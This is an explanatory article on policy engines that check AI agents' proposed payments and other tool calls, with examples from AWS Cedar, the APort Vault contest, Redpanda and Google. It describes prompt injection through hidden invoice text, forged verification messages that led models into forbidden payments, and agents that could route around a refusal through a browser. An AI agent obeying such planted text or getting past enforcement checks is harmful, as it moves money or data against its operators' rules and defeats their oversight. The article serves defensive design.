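# Deterministic policy engines for checking AI agents' payments and other actions

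## How a policy engine sits between an agent and a payment

A deterministic policy engine is software that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action it has proposed, such as paying an invoice. The engine runs outside the agent. It takes the proposed action, written rules and a set of facts, and returns a decision. "Deterministic" means only that the same inputs always produce the same decision, not that the rules are sensible or the facts are true.

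Programmers developed the technique before AI agents existed, to control which users of a system may see or change which data. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began offering it to control what agents do.

### Agents, tool calls and prompts

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the last. The model produces only text. To affect anything outside, the agent has to make a tool call, a structured request for another system to do something. A request to transfer money, for example, names the operation and gives the amount, the currency and the account to pay. An ordinary program around the model passes the request on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* bases its whole argument on the fact that the model can act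 only through tool calls, so a control belongs between the request and its execution.

A more obvious place for a payment limit is the prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model before it starts work, but nothing mechanical prevents a tool call that contradicts a limit written there. The limit is only more text for the model to process. If a company wrote that the agent must never pay more than €20,000 without approval, the agent would probably comply most of the time.

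An ordinary mistake is enough to produce one. Amazon wrote when it launched its product that "even with careful prompting, agents make real-world mistakes", and small error rates add up over long tasks. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes Matt Garman, the head of AWS, as saying that an agent that errs in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The exact figure is nearer 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, which is too harsh for much office work, though perhaps not for sending money.

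An email may also persuade the model without tricking it. A supplier may explain, politely and at length, why an invoice has to be paid today and why the usual approval is unnecessary this once, and the model may go along with it as a clerk under pressure might.

In prompt injection, an attacker tries to change what an agent does by placing text in material it will read. For instance, a PDF invoice might have a line of white type at the bottom that gives a different account number and tells the agent to use it. According to AWS, language models do not reliably separate commands from data, because both reach the model as the same stream of tokens, so designers should treat the model as an untrusted actor. AWS sells a product in this area, but the argument does not depend on trusting AWS. Wording a rule in the prompt more strongly does not separate it from an attack in the invoice, because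 both still reach the model through the same channel.

### The path of one payment

For example, the German subsidiary of a US company might use an agent to handle incoming invoices. The agent proposes to pay a $21,500 invoice from a supplier in Mexico. The company limits each payment to €20,000 and total daily payments to €50,000. At a rate of 0.92 euros to the dollar, the invoice comes to €19,780. The subsidiary has already paid €15,000 today, and the supplier's bank account changed two days ago.

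With a policy engine in place, the proposal goes through these steps:

1. The agent makes a tool call to transfer the money, with the amount, the currency, the supplier and the account number.
2. The enforcement point, the place in the system where a tool call stops until the policy engine has decided, holds the request.
3. The enforcement point, or a service attached to it, gathers the facts that the rules refer to. Here these include the exchange rate, the total already paid today and the date on which the supplier's account changed.
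4. The policy engine evaluates the rules against the tool call and the facts.
5. The outcome is to allow the payment, to deny it or to escalate it, which means holding it until an authorised person decides.
6. If the answer is "allow", the enforcement point forwards the tool call to the payment system, and the money moves. If it is "deny", the agent receives a refusal and can look for another way to finish its task.
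7. The system records the tool call and the decision, ideally with the facts and the version of the rules behind it.

The model takes part in the first step and, after a refusal, in whatever it proposes next. It has no part in the decision.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3, because some facts are more trustworthy than others. In an example from AWS, a shop's agent may give bulk discounts only to top-tier customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. For the invoice payment, the engine can safely take the dollar amount from the tool call, because the payment system will send that same amount even if the agent has misstated it. But a field in which the agent reports that it has verified the new bank account is very weak evidence that it did so. The exchange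 rate, the day's total and the history of the supplier's account have to come from records that the agent cannot write to.

Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses, returns only allow or deny, so the designer has to build escalation to a person separately. In one arrangement, which AWS describes for renewals of US food assistance, the agent may approve a routine case on its own, but if the applicant's income has changed, a prohibition blocks the agent and the case goes to a caseworker. In another, the workflow pauses at a fixed point and continues only after a person has approved. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) instead puts the human step into the rule. Each rule in its language has a trigger (for example, the agent starts a financial transaction), a condition (the amount exceeds a threshold) and a consequence, which can be a request for the user's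 confirmation.

### Rules, facts and decisions

A rule is a standing statement written before the payment came up. A fact is something true at the time of the payment. A decision is the result for one tool call. The €20,000 limit is part of the rules and the exchange rate of 0.92 is a fact, and a change in either can change the decision. At a rate of 0.931, the same invoice would come to €20,016.50, which is above the limit even though the rules are the same.

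In Cedar, a permission for the invoice agent could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"TransferMoney",
  resource == Account::"operating-account"
)
when { context.amountInEuros <= 20000 };
```

Under this rule, the invoice agent may transfer money from the operating account when the amount is €20,000 or less. The first word gives the rule's effect. The three lines in brackets give its scope, meaning who is acting (the principal), the action requested and what it applies to. The last line adds a condition, where "context" stands for the details of the request, which here must include the converted amount.

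A prohibition has the same shape:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"TransferMoney",
  resource
)
when { context.supplierIsBlocked };
```

Under this rule, nobody may transfer money from any account when the supplier is blocked. The rule covers every principal and resource because its scope doesn't specify particular ones.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out the two principles that determine how such rules combine. Under default deny, the engine refuses an action unless some rule permits it. If the invoice agent tried to export the customer list, neither rule above would match, so the engine would refuse. Under forbid overrides permit, one matching prohibition defeats any number of matching permissions. The first rule permits a payment of €5,000 to a blocked supplier, but the engine still refuses it because the prohibition also matches. A prohibition can never grant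 permission. An exception written into a "forbid" rule only switches that rule off for the excepted cases, which still need a separate permission.

If the person writing the rules forgets a permission, the engine blocks legitimate work, which people notice quickly. Forgetting a prohibition is more dangerous, because a broad permission may then allow an action that nobody wanted.

The two rules are not enough to decide whether to pay the Mexican invoice. They do not cover the day's total or a recently changed bank account, and a working payment policy needs many other checks as well.

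Small errors in a rule's wording also matter. The example in AWS's documentation starts from the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so the engine would always refuse a refund of exactly $500, even though it meets the requirement.

### From application code to policy languages

Many programmers still write such checks directly into each application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons against this. The conditions are easy to get wrong, since one misplaced "not" can allow an action that should be blocked. Auditors have to read the program to find out who may do what. Changing a policy also means changing code, often in several places. The alternative is to write the rules in a dedicated language and have the application request each decision from a separate engine.

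An early standard for this was XACML, an XML-based language that the industry consortium OASIS (2003) approved in February 2003. When version 2.0 followed two years later, an executive quoted in *OASIS Signs Off on Access Control Standard* (Boulton, 2005) said companies could at last move their access rules out of "custom spaghetti code". XACML also separated the policy enforcement point from the policy decision point, which has much the same role as the policy engine here.

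The next widely used language, Rego, came from a company, Styra, which created it for its general-purpose engine, Open Policy Agent. Styra deliberately avoided a standards process so that the language could grow out of practical use, according to Cloud Native Now's *Why Styra Open Sourced OPA*. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) lists Goldman Sachs and Netflix among the organisations running the engine in production.

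AWS released Cedar as open source in May 2023. Its designers gave up some expressive power to make it faster and to let other software analyse its rules mathematically. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, Cedar reached decisions roughly 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications.

These languages were not designed for language models, but they need little adaptation for agents, because the agent takes the place of the user and the tool call takes the place of the request for data. AWS applied Cedar to agents in Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, or AgentCore Policy. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a trial version on 2 December 2025, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) reports that the product became generally available in thirteen AWS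 regions on 3 March 2026. Its enforcement point is the AgentCore Gateway, a service between the agent and its tools. A company writes its rules in Cedar, or describes them in English for a language model to translate, and attaches them to the Gateway. The Gateway also hides from the agent any tool that the rules would always deny.

AWS has since added two pieces. Cedar considers one request at a time, so it can't enforce a limit such as €50,000 a day. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. AWS then introduced Greenlight, a trial service that drafts rules from a company's own documents, checks them for conflicts and deploys the approved ones to the Gateway. In Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to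 stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), early users including a mortgage-audit firm and Delta Air Lines describe how they intend to use it, but they have no results to report yet.

### No way round the enforcement point

These checks work only if every path to the money passes through the enforcement point. AWS says that its enforcement applies to tool traffic "routed through the Gateway". Suppose the invoice agent can also log in to the bank's website through a browser, or write to the file from which the accounting system makes its nightly payments. It can then pay the supplier without the engine ever receiving a request, however good the Gateway's rules are. Even an agent with no malicious intent could do this if it meets a refusal and looks for another way to finish its task.

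The gaps can be mundane. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for rules that depend on earlier actions, notes that these rules do not control requests between a Gateway and certain targets when they are in different AWS accounts or regions. The same page describes a mode in which the engine only logs what it would have decided. This mode is useful for trying out a rule, but if a company forgets to switch to enforcement, the engine will log payments that break the rule without blocking them.

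Closing the gaps is mostly ordinary security work. The bank credentials should be kept with the payment tool behind the enforcement point, where the agent can't access them, and the agent must not be able to edit the rules or the records that supply the facts. Greenlight partly does this by blocking connections to any tool or network destination that a team hasn't approved.

Even a mathematical check of the rules leaves the condition in place. Garman told his audience that the logic behind Greenlight proves that an agent cannot break a specified rule. His colleague Bice gave the accurate version in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the same launch. He said the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modelled. The proof does not cover the browser if the model of the system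 omits it.

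## The case for fixed rules outside the model

If a payment limit is in a model's prompt, the model enforces it with the same reasoning that a misleading invoice can sway. AWS therefore argues that the model "can't be responsible for enforcing its own constraints" and that a separate layer that auditors can examine should decide whether to allow a payment.

The case for fixed rules holds even without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, by Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data-software company Redpanda (2026), describes an agent that has to summarise the issues in one engineering project but whose login can read many projects. A person with the same login would mostly open the records that the job needed. The agent can read everything the login allows, and whatever it reads may affect its next step. The database would accept all of these requests,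 because a login determines what the agent can reach, not what belongs to the task. Likewise, the invoice agent's bank credentials would let it pay a stranger as well as the Mexican supplier.

AWS considers some other remedies and judges them inadequate. A fixed workflow removes much of the uncertainty, but it also removes most of the reason for using an agent. If a person has to approve every action, they get tired and start approving without looking. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than a prompt but hard to audit, whereas an auditor can test a central engine's rules without running the agent. AWS adds the condition that the rules must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A few dozen short rules probably meet that condition, but thousands of overlapping ones may not.

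Fixed rules also make past decisions easier to audit. If the log holds the tool call, the facts and the version of the rules, an auditor who asks months later why a payment went out can run the decision again and get the same answer. Asking the model again may produce a different one. Policy is also simpler to change, because someone edits a number. Uchibeke (2026) points out in *Before the Tool Call* that a company relying on the model's training would have to retrain the model.

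### The Open Agent Passport

Uchi Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, a Toronto company that develops software for checking agents' actions. In March 2026 he published the design as an open standard, the *Open Agent Passport (OAP) Specification*. A passport is a signed record that identifies an agent, lists the kinds of action it may take and sets limits, such as $5,000 per payment. A policy pack is a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds.

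For each tool call, the engine works through these steps:

1. It refuses the call if the passport is inactive.
2. It refuses if the passport does not list this kind of action or if no policy pack covers it.
3. It refuses if the issuer has not verified the passport's holder as thoroughly as the pack requires.
4. It tests the pack's rules and refuses if any of them matches, for instance because the amount exceeds the limit.
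5. It escalates the call if the passport requires approval.
6. Otherwise it allows the call.

In this design, the passport grants permission and the rules in the pack can only remove it. If the engine is unreachable, the enforcement point refuses the call. Every decision produces a signed log entry. Uchibeke measured a median decision time of 53 milliseconds, which is short compared with the several seconds an agent often needs for a task.

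The engine receives the recipient, amount and currency as separate values, but not the conversation. In *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, on his company's blog, Uchibeke concludes that "there is no surface area for prompt injection because there is no prompt". This is right about the decision itself, but an attacker can still influence the values that reach the engine. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to use a different account number, that number arrives in the tool call. The engine blocks the payment only if it checks the number against a list of approved accounts, but that check works however convincing the text was.

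But the list can be wrong. The Mexican supplier's account changed two days ago. If a clerk entered the new number because of a forged letter, the engine will find the attacker's account on the list and allow the payment.

The passport also identifies the agent but not the person giving it orders. *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes this criticism and presents a competing design that checks the sender of each message. Without that check, the engine cannot distinguish the finance director's order from an impostor's if both lead to the same tool call. Uchibeke himself says his design does not cover harm from actions the policy permits or attacks on the software that is supposed to call the engine.

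### The APort Vault experiment

To test the design, Uchibeke opened a simulated bank to the public and offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk its agent into making forbidden payments. He first reported that attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none under a restrictive one. However, the permissive policy let the agent pay anyone, so the engine was supposed to allow the payments. The restrictive policy gave the agent no ability to pay at all, and Uchibeke calls that level "unwinnable by design". The comparison is a useful check that the engine follows the policy it has, but it doesn't show how the engine handles a policy that permits some payments and forbids others.

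The later study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), is a better test. It replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written during the contest on 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from eight developers. It replayed each attack once with only the attacker's last message and once with the attacker's full sequence of messages. It also ran the attacks with the model alone and with the engine between the model and the payment tool, keeping the prompt and the model's settings the same. About 92% of the planned runs finished, a total of 225,964.

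The useful comparison covers Levels 2 to 4 of the contest. The agent was allowed to pay three named recipients at Level 2 and only one at Levels 3 and 4. A run counted as a failure if money went to anybody else. Uchibeke identified failures from the record of executed tool calls, so the main result does not depend on anyone's reading of a conversation.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the engine |
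|---|---:|---:|
| All runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some models did not complete every replay with the engine. On the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay form that finished both ways, there were 105 failures without the engine and none with it.

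The engine refused only 187 of the 25,640 payment calls it evaluated, so it did not score zero by refusing everything. Of the refused calls, 148 named a forbidden recipient. Still, the 25,370 runs with a payment are limited evidence that the engine is useful. All but 556 came from Level 4, where the prompt told the agent to process documented transfers to its one approved recipient. Every request also came from an attack. The study included no ordinary invoices, so it does not show how often the engine would hold up payments to legitimate suppliers.

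In eight sessions, attackers imitated the output of the bank's own check on a recipient, so that the check seemed to have taken place. When Uchibeke replayed the full sequences without the engine, these messages led to 111 of the 140 forbidden payments, and seven of the 14 models made at least one. With the engine there were none. The messages misled the model about what had already been verified, but the engine still compared the actual recipient with the list. This is the study's clearest support for checking the payee instead of the conversation.

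### How much the zero proves

The true failure rate could be above zero even though no failures occurred in 69,297 runs. The usual upper limit is the rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 69,297 runs, that would be 0.0043%.

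The runs are not independent, though. The same attack can appear up to 28 times, on 14 models in two forms, and one person may send many versions of the same idea in a session. Without the engine, all 140 failures came from 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke therefore counts the 790 sessions instead of the runs. By that count, the data are compatible with a forbidden payment in up to about 0.38% of sessions (3/790) with the engine. Without it, 3% of sessions produced a failure.

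Even this more careful bound needs some caution, because it assumes that the engine fails at random. A correct check against an allow-list never lets a forbidden recipient through, but if the check has a fault, an attacker who finds it might get one through every time. The 0.38% applies to sessions like those in the contest, and someone who studied the engine's code could succeed more often.

Uchibeke also had two model judges, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Grok 4.6, read the transcripts and decide whether each attack had succeeded. He measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.772 over all levels, but only 0.521 at Level 5 and 0.167 at Level 3. Grok found 99.1% of the successful attacks confirmed by the record of executed payments, while Mistral found 64.4%.

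Uchibeke takes this as a reason not to base a security result on model judges. The reason is fair, but the figures are somewhat less damning than they look. Kappa can be very low when the event being judged is rare, and at Level 3 the models on their own requested a payment in just 13 of 15,969 runs. The judges' error counts imply that they gave the same verdict in over 99% of the runs at that level. Nearly all of the confirmed cases came from Levels 1 and 5, where "success" meant any completed payment. At Level 5 most of the money went to the bank's own addresses, so a judge could reasonably conclude that no theft had succeeded. Uchibeke also planned to check the judges against human labels for about 300 runs, but he did not finish this part.

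The author sells the software that came out well, which is an obvious concern. He has reduced it by filing his plan before the runs were complete and by releasing the data and scoring code, so that others can recount the forbidden payments. The limits of the test itself are harder to address with these steps. The bank was a simulation with one payment tool, and every payment request went through the engine, so the study can't show what would happen if the agent could also reach the money through a browser.

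Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments even without the engine, so the study measured no reduction in failures for a company using one of them. Uchibeke replies that all five still requested payments under attack, and that the models' ranking at Level 1, where the agent could pay anyone, did not predict which of them would fail at the stricter levels. He also notes that a contest with $6,500 in prizes does not attract the most capable attackers. These are good reasons not to count on the five staying at zero, but they don't show that any of the five would have failed, and the overall failure rate without the engine was already low, at 0.18%. The stronger reason for using the engine is that a company can say beforehand which recipients the agent cannot pay, whichever model it uses and however skilled the attacker is.

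### Redpanda's two tiers

Redpanda's design enforces policy outside the agent's reasoning, which Millstone and colleagues call out-of-band policy enforcement. Besides allowing or refusing a request, the software can narrow it before it reaches a database, so that the agent gets only its own project's records. It can also remove fields or mask values in the response before the model reads them. These limits matter because an agent can misuse or be misled by what it reads, even if each of its requests was acceptable.

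Two parties write the rules. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and the people who build a particular agent may add a second policy that narrows this further. The software combines the two by keeping the stricter part of each:

- A request needs the owner's permission, and either policy can then refuse it or hold it for approval.
- If both set a maximum number of records, the lower number applies.
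- The agent receives only the fields that both policies allow.
- If both restrict which records the agent may see, a record has to meet both conditions.

Under the same principle, the parent company's treasury could limit payments to €20,000 and the German subsidiary could set a limit of €5,000 for its invoice agent. The lower limit would apply. If the subsidiary set €50,000 instead, the limit would stay at €20,000. In ordinary Cedar, an extra permission can widen what an agent may do, so a careless rule from the subsidiary could undo the treasury's limit unless the treasury had written it as a prohibition. Millstone and colleagues prove that, in their design, an agent's policy cannot allow more than the owner's does, provided that the agent cannot fake its identity and that all its requests pass through the software. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the owner's policy, such as the treasury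 typing €20,000 when it meant €2,000.

### Fewer finished tasks, more of them safe

APort Vault did not measure how enforcement affects ordinary work. Redpanda's August 2026 experiment comes closer, though it involved no payments. Millstone and colleagues gave agents 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The agents attempted each task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

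In the main comparison, every agent's prompt contained the same six rules about protected data, and the enforcement software also ran in half of the trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Share of trials | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and enforcement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failed | 57.6% | 0.2% |
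| Fulfilled the task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With enforcement, agents finished fewer tasks (second row) but did more useful work (third row), because the two rows count different things. "Fulfilled" counts any finished task, even if the agent broke the rules to finish it. "Safe and useful" counts a task only if the agent did the permitted work without a failure and without paraphrasing protected facts. Most of the work finished with prompt rules alone broke the rules, while nearly all the work finished with enforcement was safe.

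Some of the lost work was what the policy was meant to stop. The policy required refusing ten tasks and holding two others, but the scoring still counted the forbidden operation as completing the task. Those twelve tasks can explain up to 17 of the 18 points lost. The policy allowed only five tasks to proceed unchanged, and the agents completed them in 90% of trials with enforcement. Five tasks are far too few to show how often a policy engine would obstruct normal business.

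In the table, safe and useful completion rises by almost 37 points, but Millstone and colleagues' main estimate is 21.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.5 to 35.2. The estimate is lower because they grouped similar tasks into 35 scenarios and weighted each scenario equally, so that a scenario with twelve tasks would not count twelve times as much as a scenario with one. With this weighting, failures fall by 41.2 points instead of 57.4. The weighted figures are the better guide, though they still describe a set of tasks chosen because the policy applied to them.

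The failure rates come from recorded data and actions, but the other two measures depend partly on model judges. In 87.2% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether the agent had fulfilled the task. With the second judge, the gain in safe and useful work was 19.1 points, so the choice of judge doesn't change the conclusion much.

In the same experiment, prompt rules alone cut the share of answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules, and forbidden changes fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%. The agents revealed less in their answers, but often they had already seen the data or made the change. For a payment, this would be too late, because the wording of the answer can't reverse the transfer. With enforcement, no protected data reached the model and no forbidden change went through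 in these trials.

Millstone and colleagues also tested a model judge that reviewed the agent's messages. With this judge, 58.6% of trials failed, while none failed with enforcement on the same model. But the judge saw only the text the agent wrote after its tools had returned, so the result isn't evidence against a model judge that examines a payment before the money moves.

Neither set of experiments tested a payment that must wait for a person's approval. Redpanda's released software can hold a request but cannot send it on after approval, and in March the Open Agent Passport's escalation step existed only in the specification. Limits on a running total are also largely untested, and Redpanda's released version does not enforce them. Uchibeke acknowledges that his engine judges each call separately, so several small payments could together exceed a limit that none of them exceeds alone.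 Two of the Vault's levels had a daily cap, but the results do not separate refusals under that cap from those under the single-payment limit. The Mexican invoice needs both controls because the subsidiary has already paid €15,000 today and someone should confirm the new bank account before the money leaves.

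## The case for judging what a payment means

Suppose the Mexican invoice passes every rule. The supplier is on the approved list, someone has confirmed the new bank account, and €19,780 is within both limits. The payment may still be wrong. The employee may only have asked the agent to list the invoices due this week, or the supplier may have billed for work that the subsidiary had turned down by email. The company gave the agent authority to pay what it owes, but the tool call has no field for that purpose.

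Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an agent that can send money. The agent needs that ability if a user asks it to refund someone's payment from last week. If the user only asked for an inbox summary, the same transfer is theft. A rule that applies to every task has to permit such transfers or forbid them, and either choice is wrong for one of the two requests.

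Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) treat this in *PolicyGuard* as a limit on any check that ignores the conversation. If two identical tool calls need different decisions because of what came before them, a check that examines only the call must get one of them wrong. If 70 of 100 identical calls are legitimate, such a check makes the fewest errors by allowing them all, and it is still wrong 30 times. In the airline customer-service policy that Kang and colleagues studied, about two thirds of the requirements concern the course of the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking after seeing a full summary.

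This limit means the check needs more information, but not necessarily a model. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026), a post by a company that sells access-control software, argues that most cases that seem to need judgement need better data instead. For example, whether an agent may delete a document can depend on who owns it, which the engine can look up. Likewise, if the subsidiary recorded rejected work in its purchasing system, a rule could block the invoice.

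WorkOS concedes that rules can't settle every case. An action can satisfy every rule and still contradict the reason for the task, or combine steps in a way nobody foresaw. Sometimes a request is worded so loosely that someone has to work out what it means before any limit can apply. In these cases, a model or a person has to read the text.

### Google's semantic governance policies

In November 2026, Google was offering a preview of a product that does this reading with a model judge. A company writes its rules in plain English, and the judge applies them as written, without translating them into a policy language. Google Cloud's *Overview* describes the process:

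1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. The enforcement point, called the Agent Gateway, intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent. It finds the rules for that agent and sends them to the judge with the proposed call and the chat history.
3. The judge reads the user's request, the rules, the list of available tools, the earlier conversation and the proposed call.
4. It applies two tests. The call has to match what the user asked for, and it has to comply with the company's rules.
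5. If the call passes both tests, the response goes on to the agent. If it fails either, the gateway removes the tool call and the agent receives a denial with a reason, which it can explain to the user.

The system logs each verdict and the judge's reason. The intent test works even if a company has written no rules, and the company can switch it off.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reports an example from Google in which a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and refuses one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. No rule forbids this, and the agent has a tool for deleting drafts, but the judge refuses the deletion because the user never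 asked for it.

The intent test would help less with the Mexican invoice. If an employee tells the agent to pay everything due this week, paying the invoice matches the request whether the money goes to the supplier or to an attacker's account. The judge would need information showing that the account had changed. Google advises putting any fact that a rule depends on into the agent's instructions. That works for the date of an earnings release, but not for the day's total or a supplier's account, which can change at any time.

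Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat acknowledges another weakness in a passage quoted by Help Net Security: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends trying the policies first in dry-run mode, which logs the verdicts without blocking anything. This is a good way to find badly worded rules, but a correct verdict in the trial doesn't guarantee the same verdict for a similar payment later. The choice of model also matters, since two judges in APort Vault often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

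Google Cloud also advises companies to write exact limits such as "$50", because a model handles these better than words like "reasonable". But a fixed rule can apply an exact limit without a model. A model judge is most useful for conditions that nobody can state that precisely, and its verdicts on those conditions are the hardest to predict.

Google's judge can only allow or deny an action, but other Google controls involve a person. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that an agent working in Google's office software needs the user's confirmation for sensitive operations such as sending an email, and that cloud customers can require human approval before an agent changes a live system. A person can check a changed bank account better than the rules or the model can, because they can phone the supplier on a number the company already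 had. They can't do this for every invoice, so the company needs a way to select the few that require a call.

### A judge can believe the wrong text

In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids an agent from starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that their manager, a vice president, has approved the $50,000 budget. The agent enters the manager's address in the approval field, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation documents an approval.

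Google presents this as the system working correctly, but the only evidence of approval is a statement by the person who wants the money. A policy engine could instead check for an approval that the manager entered in a system the user can't write to. The same weakness could let the Mexican payment through if the judge accepted a forged email saying that the finance director had approved the new account.

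The problem is hard to avoid because a judge has to read the conversation to be useful, and the conversation may contain the attacker's text. The judge still offers some protection, because it has a narrower task than the agent and can compare each action with the user's original request. This is how the judge in Google's example catches the hidden instruction to delete files. WorkOS's claim that a second model checking the first "just adds a second thing an attacker can talk to" is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, though an attacker who knows about the judge can write text to manipulate it too.

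*TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative conversations, includes a version of PolicyGuard whose instructions require the model to trust values confirmed by a tool over a user's unsupported claims. The marketing manager's approval should then count only if it came from an approval system. This is a partial remedy because it works only if the model follows the instruction, whereas a rule that takes the approval from a database never receives the user's claim.

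### PolicyGuard's checklist

PolicyGuard gives the judge a checklist. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's written policy into a checklist for each tool that can change something. When the agent proposes a call to one of these tools, the judge, a second model, reads the conversation, the original policy and the checklist. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a short message about what is missing, for example that the agent has not yet offered the customer insurance. Calls that only read data skip this check.

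Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 50 simulated airline tasks, each attempted four times. They compared it with ToolGuard, which checks calls with program code that cannot read the conversation. In each test, PolicyGuard's judge was the same model as the agent, so any improvement did not come from a stronger model.

| Tasks completed correctly all four times | No guard | Code guards | PolicyGuard |
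|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Almost all of PolicyGuard's gain came from better refusals. With PolicyGuard, all three models were right every time on the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse. On the 26 tasks that required a change, the number completed correctly all four times stayed at 5 for GPT 5.4 and 6 for Gemini, and rose from 13 to 15 for Claude. With the code guards, Claude's number fell to 5 because they blocked legitimate changes.

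In the most direct test of the case for judgement, Kang and colleagues used a version without the checklist and hid the dialogue from the judge. None of the 104 attempts at tasks requiring a change then succeeded, compared with 26% when the judge had the dialogue. This shows that the policy depended on facts in the conversation, but not that a model has to extract them. If customers confirmed a booking by pressing a button, a fixed rule could check the confirmation.

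The improvement in the table is less certain for each model alone than for all three together. With only 50 tasks, several of the individual models' confidence intervals include zero. The tasks were also customer-service requests rather than payments to suppliers.

A model call for every change takes time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compared their system of fixed rules with their own version of PolicyGuard. Their version of PolicyGuard made the simulated conversations 74% longer on average, with only 347 calls over 250 conversations, while a decision by the fixed rules took microseconds. Model calls also use tokens. In a sample log in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, one verdict on a refund uses 1,859 tokens, roughly the length of a few pages. The extra time and tokens could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small changes an hour, but they are a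 weak objection to checking a €19,780 invoice, which can wait a few seconds.

### Sapien's narrower questions

Sapien, by researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, leaves much less to the judge. For each task, a language model writes a policy before the agent starts, and ordinary software then enforces it. At first, that model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a hostile invoice can't influence it. If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy can require the agent to read the invoices first, then pay only Acme and only an amount that appears on one of them.

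Code cannot check some conditions. If the user wants a summary of some notes emailed to Alice, code can check the address but not whether the summary is faithful. To check faithfulness, Sapien uses a semantic predicate, a yes-or-no question that the policy puts to a model. The model receives only the notes and the proposed email. Text in the notes could still fool it into saying yes, but the email could only go to Alice, because the rest of the policy fixes the recipient.

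Tiffany and colleagues measured how much protection would remain if an attacker controlled the agent completely and every semantic predicate wrongly passed. The fixed parts of the policies still blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, a set of short tasks that includes banking. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and attacks that misuse the tools a task needs, the fixed parts blocked 65% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

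Of the attacks that got through, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning. Usually the agent wrote harmful content into a file or message that it was allowed to write. No exact rule would have caught these attacks, which supports the case for judgement. The AgentDojo figure is somewhat inflated because 36% of the successful attacks there shared one goal, which was only to make the agent output a certain sentence and involved no tool call. The evaluation also assumed that every semantic predicate failed, so it doesn't show how many attacks a working judge would have stopped.

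The judge also blocked some legitimate work. In one case, it blocked an update to a rent payment because the user had called the payment a "standing order" but the bank's records listed it as a single payment. Semantic predicates added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, while each fixed check took less than a millisecond.

### The same policy applied three ways

None of these experiments compares a model with fixed rules on identical information. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, made that comparison for the security of agents' tools, some of which may contain hidden malicious code. Their system first converts evidence about a tool into structured facts, for example that it opens network connections. They then applied the same policy to these facts in three ways:

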